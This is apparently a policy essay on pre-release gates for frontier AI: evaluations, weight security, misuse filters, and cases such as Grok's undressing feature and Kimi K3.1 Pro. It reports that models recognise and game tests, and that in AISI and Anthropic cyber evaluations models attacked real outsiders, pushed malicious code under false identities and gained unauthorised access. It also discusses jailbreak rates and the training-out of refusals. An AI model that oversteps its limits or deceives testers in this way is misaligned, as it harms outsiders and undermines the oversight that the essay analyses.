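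Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explained in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's AISI has examined many models before release, but relies on goodwill because it can't compel companies to hand them over.

| Rule | Must the developer test? | Must it publish or report? | Must it hold back a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, for signatories | Yes, throughout the model's life | Yes, to the EU's AI Office | Yes, if it judges the risk unacceptable |
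| California's SB 53 | As its own framework provides | Yes, by the time of release | Only if its own framework says so |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | As its own framework provides | Yes | Only if its own framework says so |
| US executive order | No | No | No, though officials have used other powers |
| UK testing by AISI | No | No | No |

### What developers have promised

The wording of developers' own frameworks matters because so much depends on them. Stelling and Murray's team at SaferAI, a non-profit research group, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team supported each company's score on each criterion with relevant quotations and its reasons.

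Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
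| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The low ceiling for analysis and evaluation is the most important figure for anyone designing a gate, because it means a company has much less to gain from copying its rivals' evaluations than from copying their governance. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. This especially weakens the European gate, because a signatory that has never defined acceptable risk can hardly fail its own standard.

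The commitments to act on a bad result were also vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who could make the final decision. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, so if one lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking a promise. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody had yet thought of.

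These scores should be read with some caution because the study covers only what companies wrote, and a company might test far more thoroughly than its policy requires. The criteria check whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't measure how safe it is compared with a nuclear plant. Scoring also takes judgement, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had led the work on the benchmark. The quotations are better evidence than the percentages because anyone can check whether "may consider" commits a company to anything.

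Companies have sometimes been more cautious than their written policies require. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Without proof of danger, these developers treated an inconclusive result as a bad one, which is the right rule when the potential harm is severe. But they did so by choice, and a developer under more commercial pressure could read the same result as permission to go ahead.

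### Whether an unreliable test can be a gate

The main objection to requiring capability evaluations before use and release is that the tests aren't good enough. If a model's score depends on how the testers set up the exercise, the requirement may block safe models and let dangerous ones through, while giving people the impression that the models have been properly checked.

A lot of evidence supports the objection. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model may underperform when it recognises a test, so the results can understate its capability, while exploiting loopholes can inflate them. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

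Results also depend on how much text an AI agent may produce while working on a task. Testers cap this text, measured in small units called tokens, because tokens cost money. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of raising those caps. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's set of short cyber exercises only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. On a longer simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million.

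The researchers also estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. If a developer's framework required stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above eight hours, these models would need them when tested at the higher cap but not at the lower one, so whoever set the cap would in effect decide whether the safeguards applied.

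This problem has a partial solution. Testers can keep raising the token budget until the score stops improving, and a rule can require them to report the whole curve instead of a single figure. AISI is trying to define the smallest budget that gives an informative result. Large budgets are mainly necessary for work such as coding and hacking, where an agent can try something, see it fail and try again. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget, probably because the models had no way to check their answers.

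Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, because a bigger budget doesn't help if the model is holding back, but testers can avoid making it worse. After a serious incident in AISI's own testing, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommended counting such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appeared to think that nothing was real. A developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a bad result by saying that the model knew it was a test.

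If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating, it can do that task, whatever else the testers got wrong. But if it fails, the testers may have given it too little time or poor tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states that tests establish a lower bound on what a system can do. A test can therefore give a good reason to stop a release, but passing it is a much weaker reason to allow one.

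Whether a weak test is better than no test, as defenders of gates argue, depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and a test detects it in 14 of them with no false alarms. Six of the 86 models that pass are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 7%. If developers would otherwise have released all 100 without special safeguards, the test cuts the number of unguarded dangerous models from 20 to six. But if they would have put strong safeguards on all 100, and now remove them from the 86 that passed, the test raises that number from zero to six.

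If the dangerous models recognise the test and it catches only two of the 20, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 18%. The certificate would look the same in both cases. The danger is greatest if the most capable models are the best at recognising tests, since the test would then miss the models that matter most.

A developer should have to run a competent capability test before using or releasing a model, but a pass shouldn't by itself entitle it to drop its safeguards. A clearly bad result should trigger the protections in the framework, or stop the release if they aren't ready. An unclear result should count as bad until the developer shows otherwise, just as the burden of proof falls on a reactor owner who wants to postpone an inspection. This will sometimes impose expensive safeguards on a harmless model, but when the possible harm is severe and permanent,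 that is better than leaving a dangerous model without them. The developer can reduce the cost by testing earlier and more thoroughly.

### Gates for the tests themselves

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. Testers remove the model's safeguards and ask it to attack a target, and if the test environment has a gap, the model may attack something other than the target.

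This happened to AISI in July 2026, as its *Incident Report* describes. Researchers were comparing two simulated networks by running a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. They had deliberately left the developers' cyber safeguards off and internet access on, so that the models could download tools. In ten runs, a model took actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to press for approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

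Mythos 5 was involved in nine of the ten runs in which a model went beyond its task. That is about a fifth of the 43 runs it took part in, though it was tested under conditions that no ordinary customer has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but it also broke the rules in some runs where it had what it needed to succeed within them.

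The incident shows the danger of not reconsidering an old decision. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and acknowledged that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also had no dedicated system for monitoring the exercise in real time. Its general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour.

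Other testers have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three cases. It had missed some records, and found the fourth only in August, about seven months after it happened. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

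Under the five questions, containment and live monitoring must be in place before such a test begins. An attack on an outsider may be irreversible, and without monitoring the testers may not learn of it for months. Neither safeguard should depend on the model behaving well. AISI (2026) later wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

The institute then paused its own highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to making three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs the exercises. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its work.

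The pause lasted about two months. British testing is voluntary, so no developer had to wait, but a law that made release depend on AISI's approval could have delayed every new model during the pause. Officials would have been under pressure to waive the test or resume testing too soon. A rule that requires outside testing should therefore name a second approved tester, or let the developer release the model untested only with the protections that a bad result would require.

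## Security of model weights

A developer can act on a bad evaluation result only while it controls the model. If someone steals the weights, the developer cannot recall the copy or switch it off.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). RAND also found that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had already leaked beyond recovery, citing leaks from Meta in 2023 and Mistral, a French company, in 2024.

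A flaw in a running service is easier to fix than a theft of model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's aim to strengthen its filters within days to weeks in response to a new jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Users keep any harmful answers they already have, but the fix covers every customer because Anthropic still controls the service. After a theft, engineers can fix the vulnerability the thief used, but this protects only models that the thief has not yet taken.

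A stolen model goes out of date, which limits some of the damage. A rival company that steals one might gain only a few months. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after its developer releases a better one, and a thief can connect the stolen copy to new tools that the developer never tested.

People therefore cannot undo the harm, which answers the first of the five questions. Weight security is thus a gate unless the developer can limit exposure until the protection is ready. How much the developer can limit exposure depends on who is trying to steal the weights.

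### RAND's five levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 distinct routes of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. Some routes involve no hacking, such as bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and armed break-ins, according to the list Nevo reproduces in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

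| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Security keys, and storage of weights only on approved systems |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | An interface that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Controls that bind even the chief executive |
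| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection |

Only the SL3 example is RAND's own. The others come from ordinary office practice, Anthropic's policies and a draft standard for SL5.

The top level is demanding. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacking operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. It would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, where computers run only code that staff have tested and signed. The connection out of an enclave would be physically too slow to carry the weights. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

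### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of using weight security as a gate. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) has one standard for preventing misuse by customers and another for security. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets at once. The requirement did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic.

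The policy allowed little deferral. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it immediately, any interim measure had to give the same assurance. For example, Anthropic could store the weights on an isolated network that met the standard. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic promised to delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Training could continue without the misuse standard, which makes sense because a model can be stolen before customers have the access they would need to misuse it.

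Anthropic activated both standards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. After tests related to chemical and biological weapons, it had not established that the model needed the standards, but could not rule it out. Under the security standard, it had introduced more than 100 new controls. To access the weights, employees had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and their access expired automatically. Company devices blocked unapproved software, and Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

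Anthropic had put core protections in place and left the rest for later. It called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and said that it still had to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. The standard required only plans to audit the security programme, although outside auditors had already reviewed an early design.

### The change to the insider rule

Anthropic had narrowed the standard eight days before the release. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

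An insider counts as "sophisticated" if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, regardless of technical skill. An unskilled junior engineer with such access therefore qualifies, while a skilled hacker in the sales department without it is a "basic" insider, whom the standard still covers.

Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" in its public log of policy versions. In the policy, the company gave separate reasons for the two dangers that trigger ASL-3. For weapons, it worried mainly about many people using an unguarded model, which it thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For models that could automate junior research work, it expected the main danger to be the model sabotaging the company from inside, which requires no theft.

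Critics replied that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered, and that they might make up a large share of the technical staff. They argued that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not protected against its own engineers may not be protected against organised crime either. They also pointed out that a less careful group could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI development. Some suspected from the timing that Anthropic could not meet the old standard and had lowered it to avoid breaching it.

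The suspicion is unproven, because Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. Despite the exclusion, these employees still needed a second person's approval, and the company promised further work on insider threats when it announced the activation. Its argument about weapons is reasonable up to a point, although a thief who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. The argument about research is weaker, because the danger of sabotage does not make theft less harmful.

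The change would have been easier to defend if Anthropic had made it months earlier and said how many people it affected. The fifth question is whether someone other than the beneficiary can confirm the fix. The answer was also no, because the chief executive and another company officer decided whether Anthropic met the standard. After the change, ASL-3 covered less than RAND's SL3, which includes insider threats in general.

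### Where developers stand in 2026

Developers do not publicly state which of RAND's levels they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests that both companies take the top level seriously, but contributing did not commit either company to it.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It also says that security roughly in line with SL4 would probably be necessary for two kinds of model: one that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and one that could automate AI research. For the second kind, it says that even insiders with the highest access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. This would again cover the people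 whom the 2025 change excluded.

But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. The policy also replaces the earlier promise to delete weights or pause training with narrower promises to delay, which depend largely on what competitors do. The company has therefore described a higher level of security without requiring itself to reach it before proceeding.

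In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of its main list of security improvements by July 2027. The group behind the SL5 draft hopes to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. If all three estimates are right, the models that most need protection will arrive months before the improvements are due and at least a year before SL5 is possible.

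Money alone won't close the gap quickly. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers cannot add some protections at short notice, because secure buildings take a long time to construct and chip makers need years to design new security features. Some current AI chips still depend on the host computer's processor to protect data in memory, and are not designed to resist physical attack. The group wants laboratories to prepare early enough to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

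Anthropic has begun to test what isolation would involve. The first phase was an inventory of components with an early estimate of costs and timelines. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the company moved the deadline for this phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more urgent improvements. In May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had given little attention to the project's physical security work. At Veterans Affairs, too, engineers fixed software flaws faster than the department made changes that needed budgets and staff.

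### What to require before training

If a model needs SL5 security and nobody has achieved it, a strict gate would stop work on that model for a year or more. Deferring the requirement would let the work continue, with the risk that a determined state might steal the weights. Pentagon suppliers may face a similar choice if section 1513's top tier takes effect.

Developers can reduce the problem by tying the security level to the model's measured capability, as Anthropic's recommendations do, so that a weak model doesn't need the strictest protection. But testers can measure a capability only after training has produced it, so the first model to cross a threshold may spend weeks under the lower level of security while they test it. A developer should therefore choose the level from a forecast made before training, with a margin for error. The forecast also has to look years ahead, because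 a secure building takes too long to construct for a developer to order it only after seeing a test result.

Another answer is to make a core of protections a gate and stage the rest. The core would have four parts:

- **Limited access.** Few people can reach the weights, each of them needs a second person's approval, and permission expires.
- **Control of outbound data.** The systems that hold the weights can send data out only slowly, and unusual traffic triggers a block.
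- **Logging.** The company records every use of the weights, and someone who cannot alter the records reviews them.
- **Checks on insiders.** The company vets everyone with access and watches for misuse, without exempting senior staff.

Limits on outbound data work because the weights of an advanced model are so large. RAND put them in the terabytes. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. For a model of two terabytes, the figures are:

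| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy the full weights | Time if the thief compresses them to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

AISI's general monitoring took three days to flag its models' attacks on outsiders. A company that reacted as slowly would lose the weights at the middle speed but could still stop the thief at the lowest one, even if the weights were compressed. The limit therefore works only if logging reveals the theft before the transfer finishes. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, which is one reason the core has to include checks on insiders.

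The same approach does not protect a company's research methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen to steal one. A rival could use stolen methods to train a similar model, though it would still have to pay for the training.

Slower projects, such as shielded buildings, redesigned chips and a vetted supply chain, are outside the core. A remediation plan for these should set start dates as well as end dates. Otherwise, a developer that promises a secure data centre by 2029 can appear to be on schedule throughout 2027 without having signed a building contract.

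Staging has two weaknesses. Companies that help define the core will be tempted to include only the measures they already have. The core would also stop many criminals and make theft harder for a state, but it probably would not stop a state's top-priority operation, so an approver should not treat the core as an interim measure against such an operation.

The last answer is to hold training until security catches up. Only this avoids the risk altogether, since there would be no new weights to steal. Anthropic's recent six-week delay was a mild version of it. As with other gates, the objection is that rivals may continue. Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that if careful companies stop alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the world may be less safe. This is a serious argument against a single company waiting until 2029, but a much weaker one against waiting a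 few weeks to finish the core.

A developer should therefore have the core in place before it trains any model that it expects to be dangerous in the wrong hands. For most such models, the slower projects can follow under a plan. If a state would make stealing the model a top priority, however, the developer should reach SL4 or SL5 before training, based on the five questions, because the harm is permanent and the core does not limit exposure enough. A developer that trains such a model without that protection has in effect waived the requirement for the years until the protection exists. A government should decide whether to grant that waiver, because the developer profits from the model while the public shares the risk.

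### Publishing the weights

Some developers choose to publish their weights. RAND notes that securing particular copies then has no value, and that developers should base the decision to publish on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it. Publication is therefore a separate decision, not an easier way to meet a security requirement.

Weight security matters until the day of publication. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights in June, and its evaluations find in May that the model can help design a nerve agent. The developer can still cancel the release, but that keeps the weights private only if nobody has already taken a copy.

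Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't complete a remediation plan for that model. It can release a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. Users can also train the model further so that it stops refusing requests. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that this might make it difficult or impossible for a model with published weights to pass the ASL-3 tests for resistance to misuse.

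The developer therefore has to meet every other safety requirement before publishing the weights, including some that could wait in a hosted release. It must complete the evaluations and include versions that testers have retrained to remove the refusals, since some users will do the same. If the model is safe only with filters or monitoring, the developer should not publish it. A developer that is unsure can offer the model as a hosted service for several months to see how people try to misuse it, and then publish the weights.

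## Safeguards against misuse

A developer that runs a model as a hosted service handles every request and answer on its own computers, so it can keep adding protections after release. Some misuse safeguards can therefore be deferred to a remediation plan, depending on the harm they prevent and on how many people can use the model before the fix arrives.

### How the layers work

Developers normally combine several safeguards, so that a harmful request has to get past all of them.

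*Refusal training* trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. People rate its answers, including refusals, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers also attack the model and train it to resist the attacks that worked. *Filters*, also called classifiers, are separate programs that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. *Account checks* establish who is asking, and range from confirming an email address to verifying that a customer works at a hospital laboratory. *Limited access* restricts a model, or one risky feature of it, to a chosen group.

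| Layer | Strengthening it on a hosted service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Slower, because the developer has to retrain and retest the model | Possible only in a new version, and users can train the refusals out |
| Filters | Days to weeks | Users can leave them out |
| Account checks | Quick for new accounts, slower for existing customers | Impossible, because users need no account |
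| Limited access | Immediate, if the developer can switch off the feature | Impossible |

None of these layers is reliable alone. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled attackers who had ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, according to developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of success is about 7% for one attempt and 97% over 50. Closing the account after three attempts would cut the chance to about 19%, but only if the attacker can't quickly open another account. A filter that does well in testing may therefore depend on account checks that the developer planned to add later.

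One trick, such as writing a harmful request in code, may defeat the model's refusals, the request filter and the answer filter. Adding layers therefore helps less than it would if they failed independently, in which case three layers that each missed one harmful request in ten would let through only one in 1,000. An approver should ask whether testers attacked the layers together or one at a time.

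### Which harms allow a later fix

Developers cannot defer safeguards that stop a model from helping users build mass-casualty weapons. Nobody can take the instructions back, and a careful user can make the questions look like ordinary laboratory work, so the developer may not learn of the misuse until someone uses the weapon. One successful user among millions is enough to cause mass casualties, and repairing the filter within a day would still be too late to stop a user who already has the instructions.

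By contrast, if a chatbot writes fake restaurant reviews, the review site can delete them, the developer can close the user's account, and the restaurant loses some customers for a while. A developer could reasonably launch with a crude filter and improve it over the next month, as long as someone reads the complaints.

Many harms fall between these two. A sexual image made from someone's photograph doesn't kill anyone, but the person in it can't get the copies back. Even if the developer corrects the tool quickly, the permanent damage can be great, because it depends on how many images people make before the correction.

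### Grok's image editor

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into his social network, X. According to a report on Newswav, on 29 December 2025 X offered users a feature for altering photographs of real people. Users could ask Grok to remove someone's clothes or put the person in a sexual pose.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X introduces the feature |
| Early January 2026 | X warns of consequences for anyone who makes illegal content with Grok |
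| 9 January | X restricts the feature to paying users |
| About 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X adds technical limits on edits that undress people |
| September | Ofcom warns platforms that they have weeks left to put measures against intimate deepfakes in place |
| October | Ofcom publishes another update on its Grok investigation |
| December | An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools takes effect, with the European Commission's own investigation of Grok undecided |

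The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted images of men and children. It sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up, that is about three million images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. Both estimates show how fast the harm grew, though neither is a count of illegal images, since a sexualised image of an adult may be lawful.

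The figure for children is less certain. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number comes from the Center's analysis and is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and classification errors could widen the range. The 23,000 figure is better treated as a central estimate of sexualised images of children than as a minimum, though even the low end of the range is appalling.

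X added its restrictions in almost the worst order. It began with a warning, which relied on users fearing punishment. It then limited access to paying users. That reduced the number of people who could make the images, and payment details may help the police trace offenders, but anyone who paid could carry on for another five days. X restricted the edits themselves last. It could instead have switched off edits to photographs of real people on the first day and restored them once a filter worked.

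Sixteen days is far too long to fix a tool that produces 270,000 sexualised images a day. Most remediation plans allow more time, and CMMC gives a contractor 180 days, but those deadlines suit problems like a missing visitor log. The new limits also did nothing about pictures that people had already saved. A tester with one photograph could have found the gap in minutes. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

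Regulators acted mostly after the damage was done. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began inquiries, The New York Times reported. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). But nine months after opening the case, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it. Ofcom warned platforms in September as it prepared to enforce measures against intimate deepfakes, but this was too late for anyone whose picture Grok had altered in January.

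The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services every year, and before they launch a feature likely to affect those risks critically. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system, and she doubts whether Europe needs new bans more than it needs to enforce its existing rules. Enforcement would help, but a regulator that reads the assessment months after launch can't prevent the first three million images. To prevent them, X would have had to show a working block before it turned the feature on.

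### What Anthropic held back

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

The same essay covers several other restrictions, which some press reports merged with the pause on release. One is a six-week delay to pretraining, which Anthropic moved from November to January and may extend if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly describes the six weeks as extra time before a public release. Anthropic also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will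 not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training.

The pause on general release is a good model for a gate because it ends when the filters reach a standard rather than on a set date. Its weakness is that Anthropic both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. Outside evaluators now have what Johnson calls "employee-like access" to the company's models, so they may at least be able to dispute a bad decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others.

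Amodei would like governments to impose similar conditions on everyone. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes a proposal to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Investors didn't seem worried about Anthropic acting alone. Nolan notes that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, but one morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a delay.

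### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

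This estimate is a good reason not to describe the delay as extra time for society to prepare. But it is a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile, because Anthropic's stated purpose was to train the next model with better security and alignment. If engineers fix a serious hole in weight security during those six weeks, the model is safer from theft even if it arrives almost on schedule. Otherwise, the delay has achieved little on either count. The estimate also doesn't apply to the pause on general release, which keeps a poorly filtered model away from the public for as long as the pause lasts.

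The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same forecasts. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Research would continue during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two results are broadly consistent, but they don't confirm each other because they come from the same forecasting model.

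Critics think two weeks is absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei himself suggests 60 to 90 days for a law. As protection against runaway AI development, 14 days looks inadequate. It is better used as a trial, because a company that has never kept its newest model out of its own research doesn't know what will go wrong when it tries.

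### Kimi K3.1 Pro and filters for downloaded models

Anthropic can hold a model back and release it later with better filters, but a developer that publishes weights has to build in whatever protection it can beforehand. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to build in such protection with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

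Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

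The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3, and anyone can now download a model that solves more than twice as many of these tasks as K3. Moonshot can better defend the release by comparing it with DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that level to below it, so an attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model gains less from Moonshot's. But this argument covers only the skills in the test, and the next developer can cite Moonshot's release to justify its own.

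It is also unclear how long the cuts will last. "Unlearning" tries to suppress knowledge a model already has, and Bengio and colleagues report that people can reverse it by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Leaving harmful topics out of pretraining seems harder to reverse. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so Moonshot can only have made its cuts in the later stage, and the evidence on pretraining may not apply. A user with a collection of working exploits could try training the model on them to add the knowledge Moonshot left out.

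In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) pointed out at the launch that nobody outside Moonshot could check Moonshot's figures until the weights came out. Outsiders could use the hosted model in the meantime, but they couldn't retrain it, and retraining is the test that matters. Because nobody can reverse the release of weights, a developer should first give them to a few trusted testers under secure conditions, and publish them only after the testers report.

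If the testers miss something in a model whose weights can be downloaded, adding a filter later won't help. A filter works on a hosted service because each request passes through the developer's computers before reaching the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs them on a machine the developer doesn't control, and can delete the filter or never install it.

### Limited access as an interim measure

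Limiting access to a hosted service can reduce harm while engineers finish the other safeguards. How well this works depends on how the developer chooses the users.

Releasing a feature to a small random sample of users is a good way to find common problems. If X had given its photo editor to 1% of users and they had behaved like everyone else, they would have made about 2,700 sexualised images on an average day, not 270,000. Staff could have noticed and switched the feature off. Those images would still have harmed people, so a limited release doesn't justify skipping an easy test beforehand.

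A random sample of users is almost useless for guarding against weapons misuse. Suppose one user in a million wants to build a weapon. A 1% sample of 80 million users would include 800,000 people but, on average, less than one such user. The developer would probably learn nothing or learn too late. It needs to vet users instead, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which went first to organisations the US government had vetted. Even then, the developer should keep its weapons filters on, because a vetted company may have unvetted employees and a thief may steal a customer's password.

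The developer also has to decide what must happen before it gives more people access. If access widens on a fixed date regardless of what testers find, the limit on access stops serving as an interim measure on that date, even if the safeguard is still missing.

### The cost to defenders

Strict safeguards also block people who are trying to prevent harm. A hospital's security engineer who wants to know whether attackers could exploit a flaw may ask for the same code as a criminal. Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding skills are valuable for legitimate work but could also help with cyberattacks.

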